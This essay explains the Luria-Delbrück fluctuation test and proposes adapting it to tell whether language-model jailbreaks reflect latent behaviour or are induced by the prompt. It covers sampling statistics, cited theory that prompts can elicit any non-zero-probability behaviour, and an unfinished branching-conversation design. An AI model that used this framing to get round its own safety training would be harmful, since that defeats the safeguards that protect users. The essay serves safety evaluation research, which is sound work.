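# Using the Luria-Delbrück fluctuation test to tell latent jailbreaks from prompt-induced ones

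## How the fluctuation test works and what it showed in 1943

The fluctuation test is an experiment for inferring when a trait arose. It measures how much the number of cells with the trait varies between parallel cultures. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published the test in 1943. They used the variation in their colony counts to determine whether bacteria become resistant to a virus because the virus changes a few of them or because a few had already changed before the virus arrived. Microbiologists still use the test.

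A similar question comes up with AI language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but occasionally a prompt gets past that training and the model gives harmful content it should refuse. Such a response is called a jailbreak. When a jailbreak is rare, it is not obvious whether the prompt produced the behaviour or only exposed something already in the model. Nobody seems to have published a fluctuation test on a language model. Whether one could work depends on how well the biology applies to language models, and especially on assumptions behind the 1943 experiment that short accounts tend to omit.

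### The puzzle of the survivors

A bacterial virus (a bacteriophage, or phage) added to a cloudy culture of bacteria clears the broth within hours by bursting the cells. If left alone, the culture often turns cloudy again because a few cells have survived and multiplied. *Mutations of bacteria from virus sensitivity to virus resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) reports that the descendants of these survivors often stay resistant through many generations with no virus present. The virus cannot attach to these resistant cells.

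Such survivors were very rare in the strain Luria used, somewhere between one cell in 100 million and one in 100,000. They also turned up in cultures grown from a single cell, so their resistance must have arisen between the founding of the culture and the count, and researchers disagreed about when. Félix d'Herelle and many others held that the virus itself induced the change. André Gratia and Macfarlane Burnet thought that the resistant cells arose by mutation beforehand and that the virus only killed the others. Luria and Delbrück judged that neither side had proved its case.

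This dispute was part of a wider one over whether bacteria had genes, which many biologists doubted in the early 1940s. The chemist Cyril Hinshelwood had a mathematical theory that explained bacterial adaptation without genes. Luria favoured mutation partly because he could not imagine an organism without genes. In a memoir passage reprinted in *Fascination with Fluctuation*, he calls himself "an arrogant David" facing the Goliath of physical chemistry and admits that he never really understood Hinshelwood's mathematics.

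Researchers in 1943 could not identify resistant cells before adding the virus, because the only way to test a cell for resistance was to expose it, and the dispute was over whether exposure caused the resistance. (Replica plating, which gets around this, came later.) Retesting a survivor or its offspring does not help either, since the offspring are resistant under every theory.

Luria and Delbrück considered two indirect ways to test the mutation theory. They could grow huge numbers of tiny colonies and check whether resistant cells clustered in a few of them, but resistant cells were too rare for this to be practical. Or they could check whether the proportion of resistant cells rose as a culture aged, as it should if mutants keep arising and multiplying. Luria tried to measure this proportion and got very different results from one day to the next. At first he and Delbrück suspected bad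 technique, but they eventually realised that the mutation theory predicts large fluctuations.

### Three hypotheses

The 1943 paper sets out three possibilities, and its labels are worth keeping:

- Hypothesis a, mutation to immunity. The survivors were already resistant before the virus arrived, through a mutation that had nothing to do with it. The virus never interacted with them.
- Hypothesis b1, acquired immunity of hereditarily predisposed individuals. A mutation before exposure gave some cells an inherited predisposition to survive. The virus did interact with these cells, and the contact brought about a further hereditary change that left them fully resistant.
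- Hypothesis b2, acquired immunity that becomes hereditary after infection. No cell had any inherited advantage. Some happened to survive because of their size or age, or because of where the virus struck, and only then did they become resistant in a way that their offspring inherited.

Textbook summaries usually reduce these three hypotheses to two, "before the virus" and "because of the virus", and leave out b1. The omission matters because the fluctuation test can distinguish b2 from the other two but cannot distinguish a from b1.

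This is because the test measures whether related cells tend to survive together. Under both a and b1, a mutation happens during growth and every descendant inherits it, so survivors come in groups of relatives. Under b2, each cell survives or dies independently of its relatives. In *The Luria-Delbrück experiment*, Baake (2007) notes from a modelling perspective that it makes no difference to the colony counts whether a cell is already resistant or carries a heritable disposition that turns into resistance when it meets the phage.

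Luria and Delbrück knew this and left b1 open in their discussion, noting that the loss of the surface to which the virus attaches might happen only on contact, since nobody could detect it earlier. They thought hypothesis a more probable because of Burnet's work, not because of the colony counts. In some of Burnet's strains the resistant colonies looked different from the ordinary ones, so he could pick them out before any virus was present and then show that the virus did not attach to them.

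### Where the extra variance comes from

Suppose first that b2 is right. Let N be the number of bacteria in a culture when the virus arrives, and s the chance that any one of them survives. Each cell survives or dies independently, so the number of survivors follows a binomial distribution with mean Ns and variance Ns(1 − s). In these experiments s would have been tiny, so (1 − s) is close to 1 and the variance almost equals the mean. This is characteristic of the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. The result holds even if big cells survive a little more often than small ones, as long as they do not pass the advantage on.

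The decisive change could instead be a mutation during growth. In Baake's simplified model, one sensitive cell starts the culture, all the cells divide at the same time, and each new cell has a small chance p of being a new mutant. Mutants divide as fast as the other cells, and all their descendants are mutants.

A mutant that appears g generations before the end doubles g times and leaves 2^g resistant cells. The culture has only N/2^g cells at that point, so the expected number of new mutants in that generation is pN/2^g. Multiplying the two gives pN, so every generation, early or late, adds pN resistant cells to the mean.

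In the variance the factor does not cancel. Multiplying a random count by 2^g multiplies its variance by the square of 2^g. The number of new mutants in a generation is close to Poisson, so its variance is also pN/2^g, and the variance of their final descendants is (2^g)² × pN/2^g, or 2^g × pN. A generation further back contributes twice as much. For a culture that starts from one cell and doubles ten times, to 1,024 cells, the arithmetic runs like this:

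| Generations before the end (g) | Cells alive then | Expected new mutants | Resistant cells each one leaves | Contribution to the mean | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 2p | 512 | 1,024p | 524,288p |
| 8 | 4 | 4p | 256 | 1,024p | 262,144p |
| 5 | 32 | 32p | 32 | 1,024p | 32,768p |
| 2 | 256 | 256p | 4 | 1,024p | 4,096p |
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,024p | 1 | 1,024p | 1,024p |

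Mutations in the first generation supply half of the variance, and those in the second supply a quarter. Over all ten generations, the mean is 10,240p and the variance is 1,047,552p, about 102 times the mean. This ratio hardly depends on p, so researchers can use it without knowing the mutation rate. A jackpot is a culture with a very high count because its mutation came early and a large share of the cells inherited it.

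Luria and Delbrück did the sum for continuous growth. They measured time in units of the average division time divided by ln 2, so that a population grows by a factor of e in each unit. Let t be the length of growth in those units, N the final number of bacteria as before, and *a* the mutation rate, meaning the chance of mutating per bacterium per unit of time (the letter has nothing to do with hypothesis a). A clone that began τ units before the end has grown to e^τ cells, while the number of clones that began in a short interval dτ at that moment averages *a*N e^(−τ) dτ. Adding up the contributions from τ = 0 to τ = t gives

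mean = *a*tN

variance = *a*N(e^t − 1)

and the ratio of variance to mean is (e^t − 1)/t. For a culture that grows from 100 cells to 240 million, t is about 14.7 and the ratio comes to roughly 160,000. Under b2 it is 1.

### Slot machines and small samples

No real experiment gives a ratio of 160,000. Nearly all of that theoretical variance comes from mutations in the first few generations. The culture then holds only a few hundred cells, and the chance that any of them mutates is a few in a million, so an experimenter with a hundred tubes will almost never see such an early mutation.

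Luria and Delbrück compared resistant counts to the returns from a fair slot machine. A player who pulls the lever a limited number of times will probably get back much less than they put in, because only rare, large jackpots bring the average return up to its proper value. Similarly, the average count over a handful of cultures is a poor guide to the true mean. Luria later said that the idea came to him in February 1943 at a faculty dance at Indiana University, where he was teasing a colleague about losing dimes in a slot machine when it paid out. Baake tells this story about Delbrück instead.

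To get predictions that an experiment of limited size could match, Luria and Delbrück calculated a "likely" mean and variance for a set of C cultures. They ignored mutations that occurred before the time when, on average, one mutation would have occurred across all C cultures combined. The likely mean is then *a*N ln(NC*a*), the likely variance is C*a*²N², and the ratio of variance to mean is NC*a*/ln(NC*a*). Here NC*a* is the total number of mutations expected in the whole experiment. If that number is 100, the ratio is about 22, which is far below 160,000 but still easy to distinguish from 1.

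This correction is a rule of thumb. The cut-off is chosen so that, on average, about one mutation occurs before it. Luria and Delbrück estimated that at least one does in a little more than half of all experiments, and in those experiments the observed variance is higher than predicted.

### What Luria counted

Luria worked with *Escherichia coli* strain B and a virus that the paper calls α, later known as T1. For each experiment he started between five and 100 similar cultures, let them grow to saturation, and spread all or part of each one on a plate already covered with virus. Microscopy showed that sensitive cells burst very quickly, so each colony that grew over the next day or two came from a cell that was already resistant when plated.

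Before interpreting the scatter, he had to show that the plating did not cause it. As a control, he plated ten samples from a single culture. Samples from one well-mixed tube should differ only by chance under either hypothesis, so their variance should match their mean. The table shows all three of these controls and six of the ten experiments on separate cultures, with variance-to-mean ratios calculated from the printed figures.

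| Experiment | Plates | Mean resistant colonies | Variance | Variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a, one culture | 10 samples | 16.7 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 11a, one culture | 10 samples | 51.4 | 27 | 0.5 |
| 3, one culture | 10 samples | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 10, separate cultures | 8 cultures | 23.8 | 84 | 3.5 |
| 11, separate cultures | 10 cultures | 62 | 3,498 | 56 |
| 17, separate cultures | 12 cultures | 30 | 6,620 | 221 |
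| 21a, separate cultures | 19 cultures | 3.8 | 40.8 | 11 |
| 22, separate cultures | 100 cultures | 10.12 | 6,270 | 620 |
| 23, separate cultures | 87 cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 | 225 |

Experiments 11a and 11 make the cleanest comparison, because their means are close (51.4 and 62) while their variances are 27 and 3,498. The control variances in the paper contain some errors. Recalculating them from the ten printed counts gives about 18, 39 and 3.3 instead of 15, 27 and 3.8, which if anything brings them closer to the means. Luria and Delbrück had already subtracted an allowance for sampling error from the variances for the separate cultures, so the true contrast is slightly larger than the table suggests. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, give 3,498 as the highest variance in the first set of cultures, but the original table has 6,620.

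These variances come largely from single cultures with very high counts. In experiment 17, one culture gave 303 colonies and the other eleven gave 64 in total. In experiment 22, one culture out of 100 accounted for at least half of all the colonies. Experiment 10 is the weakest of the set, with only eight cultures and no jackpot, and its result alone would have been much less striking.

In experiment 23, Luria plated each whole culture, so the results show the full distribution. Of 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant cells, 17 had exactly one, and four had more than 200. The mean was 28.6 resistant cells per culture. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, the chance of a culture having no resistant cells would be about four in ten trillion.

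So b2 fails badly as a complete account, but the simple mutation theory does not fit perfectly either. In almost every experiment, the counts varied more than even the corrected formula predicted: the standard deviation was 2.8 times the mean in experiment 23 and 7.8 times the mean in experiment 22, while the formula gave 1.5 for both. Luria and Delbrück attributed this to the occasional very early mutation, and suggested that actively growing cells might also mutate more often than crowded ones, which would favour large clones. They also considered whether resistance might take a generation or two to show after the mutation, but rejected this because cultures with exactly one resistant cell should then have been scarce, and there were 17. The calculated and observed frequencies agreed well at the low end of the distribution, which jackpots do not affect.

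Luria and Delbrück called the results proof that "in our case" resistance came from a heritable change independent of the virus, but suspected that other cases might be more complicated. The caution was sensible. Greenspan and Kukan point out that *E. coli* B happens to lack a working CRISPR-Cas system, a bacterial defence against phages, and that a strain with one would probably have given messier results. Holmes and colleagues, in *Luria-Delbruck, revisited* (2017), found that the 1943 data do not rule out that the virus also induced some of the resistance.

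The test can also give the opposite result. In *Stress-driven emergence of heritable non-genetic drug resistance*, Xie, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran it on the yeast *Candida albicans* and the antifungal drug fluconazole. They started 100 cultures from fewer than ten cells each, let them go through about 20 divisions without the drug, and then plated them on it. The mean number of resistant colonies was 2.63 and the variance 2.74, with no jackpots. This is the result b2 predicts, and other experiments in the paper agree with it. In cultures that had stopped growing, for example, resistance kept becoming more common while the drug was present and stayed flat without it. Resistance was heritable once it appeared, and six of 48 lineages from drug-treated cultures kept it through more than 30 generations of growth without the drug. Heritability after exposure is therefore weak evidence that a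 trait existed before exposure.

### Estimating the mutation rate from empty cultures

Jackpots make the mean unreliable, but one feature of the data is immune to them. A culture has no resistant cells only if no mutation occurred in it, and it makes no difference how large the clones would have grown. Mutations themselves, as opposed to mutants, are independent events and follow a Poisson distribution. If *m* is the average number of mutations per culture, the fraction of cultures with none is

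p₀ = e^(−*m*)

In experiment 23, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria, so the fraction without them, p₀, is 0.33 and the mean number of mutations per culture, *m*, is 1.10. With 240 million bacteria per culture, Luria and Delbrück estimated the mutation rate at 0.47 × 10⁻⁸ per bacterium per unit of time, or 0.32 × 10⁻⁸ per division.

The likely-mean formula, applied to the same experiment, gave about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, five times as high. Luria and Delbrück attributed the gap to an excess of early mutations, whose large clones raise the mean without changing the number of empty cultures. The zero-class method, however, discards everything about a culture except whether its count is zero, and the experimenter has to test the entire culture, since a sample might miss the only resistant cell. It also needs a reasonable balance of empty and non-empty cultures. Microbiologists still use it. In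 *Complementary killing activities of Pbunavirus LS1 and Bruynoghevirus LUZ24 phages*, the researchers filled 90 wells and accepted the estimate only if between 20 and 80 of them showed no survivors.

The formula for the mutation rate assumes that the mutation theory is true, so it cannot test the theory, as Luria and Delbrück noted.

### What the inference depends on

Getting from "the variance is large" to "the change came first" takes several conditions, and Luria arranged or checked most of them.

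The founding cells have to be sensitive, so Luria started each culture with only 50 to 500 bacteria. Even at the highest resistant fraction he usually saw, one in 100,000, a culture with 500 founders had about a half-percent chance of including a resistant one. Small inocula also keep jackpots rare. If cultures start with so many cells that several mutate at the first division, every culture gets early mutants and the differences between cultures average out. M. I. Bunting had used inocula of about 100,000 cells to study colour variants in another bacterium, and where mutation was frequent enough, the results were reproducible from one culture to the next.

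Cells must also pass the change on to their descendants while growing without the virus, or there are no clones to detect. Luria checked this by adding virus to growing cultures of resistant strains. The virus would have multiplied in any cells that had reverted to sensitivity, but it did not multiply over several hours. A predisposition that lasts only as long as one cell's size or age counts as b2. One that lasted a few generations and then faded would presumably fall in between, with small clones and a modest excess of variance.

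Other assumptions matter for estimating the mutation rate but much less for the basic contrast. *rSalvador*, which describes a software package for analysing these experiments, lists the usual ones: cells grow unimpeded, each division has the same chance of producing a mutant, mutants grow as fast as other cells, and mutants do not revert. If mutants grew somewhat more slowly, the formulas would give an inaccurate rate, but early mutations would still leave bigger clones than late ones.

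The virus must not be a strong mutagen. If it had caused many mutations on arrival, those would have far outnumbered the earlier ones, and the counts would have looked like b2. According to Baake, the experiment shows when the mutations arose, not why.

The test requires a counting method that adds no variance of its own. The samples from a single culture confirmed this, but they could not show that the tubes themselves were alike. If b2 were true but cells survived much better in some tubes than in others, the variance between tubes would exceed the mean even without mutation. To produce the result of experiment 23 this way, the chance of survival would have to vary between supposedly identical tubes with a standard deviation nearly three times its average. It is hard to think of anything that would cause so much variation among tubes of identical broth. Uneven survival deserves much more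 weight as an explanation when the units are less uniform than Luria's tubes.

Finally, the cultures have to grow separately before the virus is added. Robert Robbins, who introduced a 2001 reprint of Luria and Delbrück, illustrates this with 64 bacteria, of which 12 are resistant and belong to two families. Dividing them by ancestry into eight groups of eight gives resistant counts of 8, 4 and six zeros, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 7.75. When the same 64 cells are shuffled before being divided, the variance in his examples drops to between 1.25 and 1.75. Every resistant cell still comes from an earlier mutation, but the counts are no longer evidence of that. The 90 wells in *Complementary killing activities of Pbunavirus LS1 and Bruynoghevirus LUZ24 phages* are like the shuffled groups, because the researchers filled them from a single culture and added the phage straight away.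 This is a reasonable way to estimate how common resistant cells are, but it cannot show when the resistance arose, since all the wells share one history until exposure.

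## Stating the question for a model, and why resampling one prompt cannot answer it

A language model writes its response in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores depend on the text so far, which begins with the prompt, and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, turns them into probabilities with a formula called the softmax, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the top-scoring tokens. At temperature zero the software takes the top token every time.

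The weights, the prompt and the settings therefore fix a probability for every possible response. If a judge (a person, a classifier or another model) labels each response as a jailbreak or not, they also fix the probability *p* that a response to this prompt is a jailbreak. A single response gives little information about *p*. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on four models, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts led to a refusal under some combinations and compliance under others. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar note in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that two outputs can differ by chance alone, so comparing one output before a change with one after it cannot show that the change had an effect.

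### The three hypotheses, restated

In the analogy with 1943, the jailbreak prompt is the virus and a jailbreak is a surviving cell. The three hypotheses become:

- Latent behaviour (hypothesis a). The model already produces the unsafe response at some measurable rate without the jailbreak prompt.
- Latent susceptibility (hypothesis b1). A disposition exists before the jailbreak prompt but shows only when someone applies that prompt.
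- Prompt-induced behaviour (hypothesis b2). The prompt supplies what the behaviour needs, so the behaviour has no appreciable rate without it.

The analogy breaks down in two places. Luria could not look for resistant cells without adding the virus, but anyone can give a model a harmful request without a jailbreak and count how often it complies. This baseline rate tests hypothesis a directly. If it is negligible, the remaining question is whether b1 or b2 is correct, and a fluctuation test can in principle distinguish them.

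The other difference is less helpful. The surviving bacteria in 1943 passed on their resistance, whereas answering a prompt does not change a model's weights. Earlier text can influence later text within a conversation, but a new conversation normally starts from the same state as the last one and inherits nothing from it.

### How rare counts as absent

Taken literally, "already present" is true of almost any behaviour. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so at any temperature above zero every text has some chance of appearing, unless the software cuts off the least likely tokens, as it often does. The definition of latent behaviour therefore needs a probability threshold.

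A tiny probability can still matter. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain conditions, a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. They score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that the ill-behaved component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. They also assume that the two components stay distinguishable, in the sense that each further sentence typical of the ill-behaved component favours it over the other by more than β on a logarithmic scale, on average. If α is above zero, there is then a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any margin ε, and its length in sentences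 need be no more than

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The length of this prompt depends on α only through its logarithm, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for behaviours such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration in the LLaMA family of models, so the prompt grows by at most about 1.4 sentences.

They put log 1/α between 18 and 30, so α would lie between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. These figures are rough, because nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, and the experiments substituted models fine-tuned to show the behaviour. But if baseline rates are anywhere near that low, no feasible number of plain requests would reveal the behaviour, even though it would be present in the theorem's sense.

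In *Mission Impossible*, a later theoretical paper, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) count a model's output for a given prompt as harmful only if the total probability of its harmful responses exceeds a preset threshold. They also hold the temperature and other sampling settings fixed. This matters because, in experiments they cite, researchers got harmful responses from safety-trained models with plain requests, just by changing those settings. The same weights can therefore be above the threshold under one setting and below it under another, so a claim that a behaviour is latent has to specify both the threshold and the settings.

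The threshold also determines how many plain requests an experimenter must test before calling a jailbreak "absent". Suppose the experimenter ignores rates below one in 10,000. At exactly that rate, 30,000 plain requests would have a 5% chance of producing no jailbreak, so ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 requests without a jailbreak.

### What the prompt supplies

Frozen weights make it hard to say what "prompt-induced" could mean. Once training ends, the weights and settings determine the model's response probabilities for every possible prompt. In that sense, every jailbreak reveals a disposition that was already there. Latent susceptibility would then cover every case where the baseline is negligible, and no case would fall under b2.

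Much of the theory of jailbreaking assumes some version of the claim that the unsafe output was available from the start. Wolf and colleagues start from a mixture that already contains the ill-behaved component. Su and colleagues assume that safety training leaves harmful responses within the model's range. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) propose a model in which an adversarial prompt shifts probability towards regions of output that were already unsafe. These may be good descriptions of how jailbreaks work, but they are not evidence that a particular jailbreak was latent, because they assume latency.

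A more useful question is how much of the response comes from the prompt. At one extreme, the prompt contains the entire harmful text and the model only repeats it. At the other, the prompt contains no information about the subject and the model gives a detailed answer, which must draw on what it learned in training. Most real cases presumably fall in between.

Research on ordinary tasks has tried to make a similar distinction. In in-context learning, a language model does a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides this ability into task recognition, where the examples only show the model which familiar task it faces, and task learning, where the model learns a new rule from them. Task recognition resembles latent susceptibility, and task learning resembles prompt-induced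 behaviour.

To separate the two, they ran 16 text-classification datasets in three versions:

- with the correct labels on the examples, so that both abilities could help
- with random labels, so that the examples still showed what kind of task it was but the pairing of text and label taught nothing
- with arbitrary symbols in place of the labels and no description of the task, so that the model had to work out the mapping from the examples.

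With random labels, even the smallest models, at 350 million parameters, did better than chance with eight examples, but larger models and more examples helped little. With arbitrary symbols as labels, performance improved with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the correct labels. If jailbreaks work similarly, the same long prompt might reveal an existing susceptibility in a small model and teach a large one something new.

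Nobody has a clean criterion that sorts every response into recognition or learning. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may handle a new mapping by relating it to patterns from its training, in which case learning would be "an advanced form" of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, that the two abilities compete during training, which suggests that they are at least partly distinct.

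### A graded measure

Since both "present" and "supplied by the prompt" come in degrees, it makes sense to report how far the prompt moved the rate. Let *p*₀ be the baseline rate and *p*₁ the rate with the jailbreak prompt. The measure is

L = log₁₀(*p*₁/*p*₀)

A prompt that raises the rate from 5% to 10% has an L of 0.3, and one that raises it from one in 10,000 to 50% has an L of 3.7. If the experimenter sees no jailbreaks at baseline, the data give only a lower bound on L. With the 30,000 clean requests from the earlier example and a 50% rate under the prompt, that bound is about 3.7.

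The logarithm is a natural choice in the mixture model of Wolf and colleagues, where a prompt changes the odds of the ill-behaved component by multiplication:

odds after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Here P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the ill-behaved and well-behaved components would assign to the prompt's text. A given prompt adds the same amount to the log odds, whatever the starting odds. For rare behaviours, odds and rates are nearly equal, so L approximates this shift. At high rates, odds are the better measure, because going from 50% to 99% nearly doubles the rate but multiplies the odds by 99.

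Interpreting L requires *p*₀, because a small L could mean either that the behaviour was already common or that the prompt has little effect. L also cannot distinguish b1 from b2, since a short phrase that triggers an existing disposition and a long prompt that supplies the whole answer could have the same L.

### Fresh calls with one prompt

Perhaps the variance could do what L cannot. The easiest data to collect come from sending a model the same prompt many times, as safety testers already do. Broadwater (2026) proposes a stress test, modelled on reliability engineering, that samples identical prompts repeatedly "to surface latent failure modes", including unsafe responses. This is a sensible way to find failures too rare to show up in one attempt, but it does not show whether they are latent in the sense of predating the prompt.

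Suppose someone makes 1,000 calls with one jailbreak prompt, divides them into 20 batches of 50 to stand in for Luria's cultures, and compares the variance of the jailbreak counts with their mean. Every call starts from the same weights and the same prompt, with new random numbers, and nothing carries over from one call to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this is unusual, since people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors cannot undo a treatment to try it again. The calls are independent trials with the same probability *p* of a jailbreak, so the number of jailbreaks in a batch of M calls follows a binomial distribution with mean M*p* and variance M*p*(1 − *p*), whether the jailbreak is latent or prompt-induced.

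Suppose two models both produce jailbreaks in 2% of responses to the prompt. One also does so in 2% of responses to the plain request, while the other never does. In batches of 50 responses to the prompt, the number of jailbreaks has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.98 for both models. Sampling more responses to the prompt would estimate the 2% rate more precisely but would not distinguish the models.

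The counts are still binomial even if something early in a response largely decides whether it becomes a jailbreak. Suppose one response in 100 opens with a sentence of agreement, and 90% of those go on to give the harmful content, while responses without that opening never do. Like an early mutation, the opening strongly affects what follows, but no other call inherits it, so each call has the same 0.9% chance of a jailbreak.

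*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) also treats repeated attempts on one harmful request as independent, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. The paper compares this formula with data on 159 harmful requests put to several leading models of the time, and the results for each request followed the predicted exponential curve. The attempts varied the wording at random, but random draws from one fixed set of variations are still independent trials with a single overall rate. The comparison is only a weak test of independence, because a curve that averages over attempts would barely change if neighbouring attempts were linked. The better reason to expect independence is that a fresh call has no record of earlier ones, though a real service can depart from this.

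So a batch of fresh calls is equivalent to Luria's control, the ten samples from one culture. Anyone who applied the 1943 rule mechanically would see a variance-to-mean ratio near 1 for every rare jailbreak, take it for b2, and conclude that the prompt induced the behaviour, even when the behaviour was plainly there at baseline.

### Comparing different prompts

An obvious remedy is to make each prompt a unit and use many prompts, and the variance then usually does exceed the binomial value. Suppose prompt *i* has its own jailbreak rate *p*ᵢ, and these rates have mean μ and variance σ² across prompts. With M calls per prompt, the variance of the counts has two parts. Chance within a prompt contributes the average of M*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which is M[μ(1 − μ) − σ²]. Differences between prompts contribute the variance of M*p*ᵢ, which is M²σ². Adding them gives

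variance = Mμ(1 − μ) + M(M − 1)σ²

Wang uses the same split for benchmark scores, with "prediction noise" for the variation within a question and "data noise" for the variation between questions. Now define ρ as σ²/[μ(1 − μ)]. This is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single-trial outcomes that lies between units. The formula becomes

variance = Mμ(1 − μ)[1 + (M − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the binomial variance, and the part inside them is the design effect, the factor by which correlation within units inflates that variance. If every prompt has the same rate, ρ is zero and the counts are binomial. Otherwise ρ is above zero and the counts are overdispersed, meaning they vary more than independent trials with one shared probability would.

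Prompts differ in strength, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that success rates varied widely across their 159 requests. But prompts can differ this way under any of the three hypotheses. The table gives invented rates for three models, with 50 calls per prompt. For each model, half of the prompts work 19% of the time and the other half work 1% of the time.

| Hypothetical case | Baseline rate for the two halves | Rate with the jailbreak prompt | Mean count | Variance |
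|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent behaviour | 19% and 1% | 19% and 1% | 5 | 24.3 |
| Latent susceptibility | 0 and 0 | 19% and 1% | 5 | 24.3 |
| Prompt-induced behaviour | 0 and 0 | 19% and 1% | 5 | 24.3 |

With μ = 0.10 and σ² = 0.0081, ρ is 0.09 and the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.09 = 5.41. The binomial variance is 4.5. The baseline column separates the first case from the other two, but the counts are the same in all three.

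Luria and Delbrück were careful in interpreting their results, even though Luria's tubes were far more alike than prompts are. They concluded that the grouping of resistant cells indicated "a correlating cause", and that common descent was the simplest explanation. When successful jailbreaks cluster by prompt, an even simpler explanation is that some prompts work better than others.

Temperature can produce the same effect. At temperature zero, each prompt either always produces a jailbreak or never does, so every count is 0 or M and ρ is 1. With a mean rate of 10% and 50 calls per prompt, the variance would be 225, fifty times the binomial value, and a tenth of the prompts would look like jackpots. This would not be evidence of when the behaviour arose. When Wang compared models on CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, most of the variance came from differences between questions at temperature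 0.2 and from random variation between answers at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Wang measured correctness rather than jailbreaks, but the results show that the share of variance between prompts can change with temperature for the same model.

### One response per prompt

Many safety benchmarks sample only one response per prompt, so their data cannot be used to detect even that the prompts differ. When M = 1, the term (M − 1)ρ is zero, and the variance is μ(1 − μ) for any value of ρ.

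Suppose 1,000 different prompts, tried once each, produce 100 jailbreaks. Every prompt might have a 10% chance of working, or 100 of them might always work and the other 900 never. We would expect the same pattern of successes and failures either way. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for variants of a single prompt. With one response to each variant, only their average success rate affects the result. A larger benchmark does not help, because it adds more prompts rather than more trials of each prompt.

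Estimating ρ requires at least two responses per unit, and usually many more when jailbreaks are rare. Wang could separate the two kinds of variance on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, because there were about 1,000 answers to each problem. The public results for a coding benchmark had only one answer per problem, so Wang could measure only the total variance there.

Grouping the single responses afterwards does not solve this problem. Random groups have roughly binomial counts, as Robbins's 64 bacteria did after he shuffled them. Groups by topic could show real overdispersion, but the topic would then be the unit, and the excess variance would show only that some topics are easier to jailbreak than others.

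### What all the units share

A deeper problem would remain even with perfectly matched prompts and many responses to each. The cause of a latent jailbreak, in the usual sense of "latent", lies in the weights, which are the same for every call. The equivalent in Luria's experiment would be a mutation in the common ancestor of all the cultures.

If such an ancestor had acquired a mutation that gave each of its descendants a one-in-10-million chance of surviving the virus, and there were no other way to survive, each culture of 240 million cells would have 24 survivors on average, with a variance of about 24. The counts would look exactly like b2, although the cause was an inherited mutation that came long before the virus. Every culture would have inherited the same mutation, so the variance between cultures would not reveal it, even with a thousand more cultures from the same ancestor.

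Luria used small inocula to guard against a simpler version of this problem, in which some of the founding cells were already resistant. Here the trained model corresponds to the founding cell, and the question in dispute is whether it already carries the trait.

The fluctuation test therefore dates an event only relative to the split point, the moment after which the units have separate histories. What the variance can show depends on when the decisive event happened:

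| When the decisive event happens | Which trials share it | Its effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the split point | All trials in all units | No extra variance between units |
| After the split point, but before the trials in a unit separate | All later trials in that unit | Overdispersion, with jackpots if it happens early and spreads |
| Within a single trial | Only that trial | Binomial variance |

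The table assumes that the units are otherwise alike and that each has several trials. Even then, binomial counts fit both an event before the split and an event within a single trial. In a fresh conversation, the earlier event could be something the model learned in training and the later one could be an effect of the prompt, so binomial counts cannot distinguish the two explanations that the test was meant to separate.

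The underlying mathematics also applies beyond viruses. *Criticality in the Luria-Delbrück model with an arbitrary mutation rate* (Pan, Lin and Amir, 2024) applies it to DNA repair, where the event is far more common than a mutation. But renewed searches in December 2026 found no published application to a language model, so any design for one is still a proposal.

Such a design must split its units before the event it is meant to date. If the question is whether something earlier in a conversation made the model susceptible, the units can be conversations that develop separately before anyone applies the jailbreak prompt. If the suspected cause is in training, the units must be copies of the model trained separately from a point before that cause could have acted, which is far more expensive.

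## Designs that branch conversations and partial responses

When every trial uses the same trained model, the units can differ only in text. An experimenter can place the split point before the jailbreak message by growing separate conversation histories. The
split point can also come after the message, in the response, if the experimenter stops responses partway and continues each one many times. The first design is a proposal, but researchers have already run experiments much like the second, mostly to study reasoning.

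### Conversations as cultures

In the first design, each conversation history stands in for one of Luria's cultures:

1. Start 40 conversations with the same model and settings. Let each run for the same number of turns on harmless subjects, with no text passing between them.
2. Freeze the histories and make 100 copies of each. The copies are exact, because a history is only text.
3. Send the same jailbreak message to every copy and sample one response.
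4. Have the judge label all 4,000 responses, and count the jailbreaks for each history.

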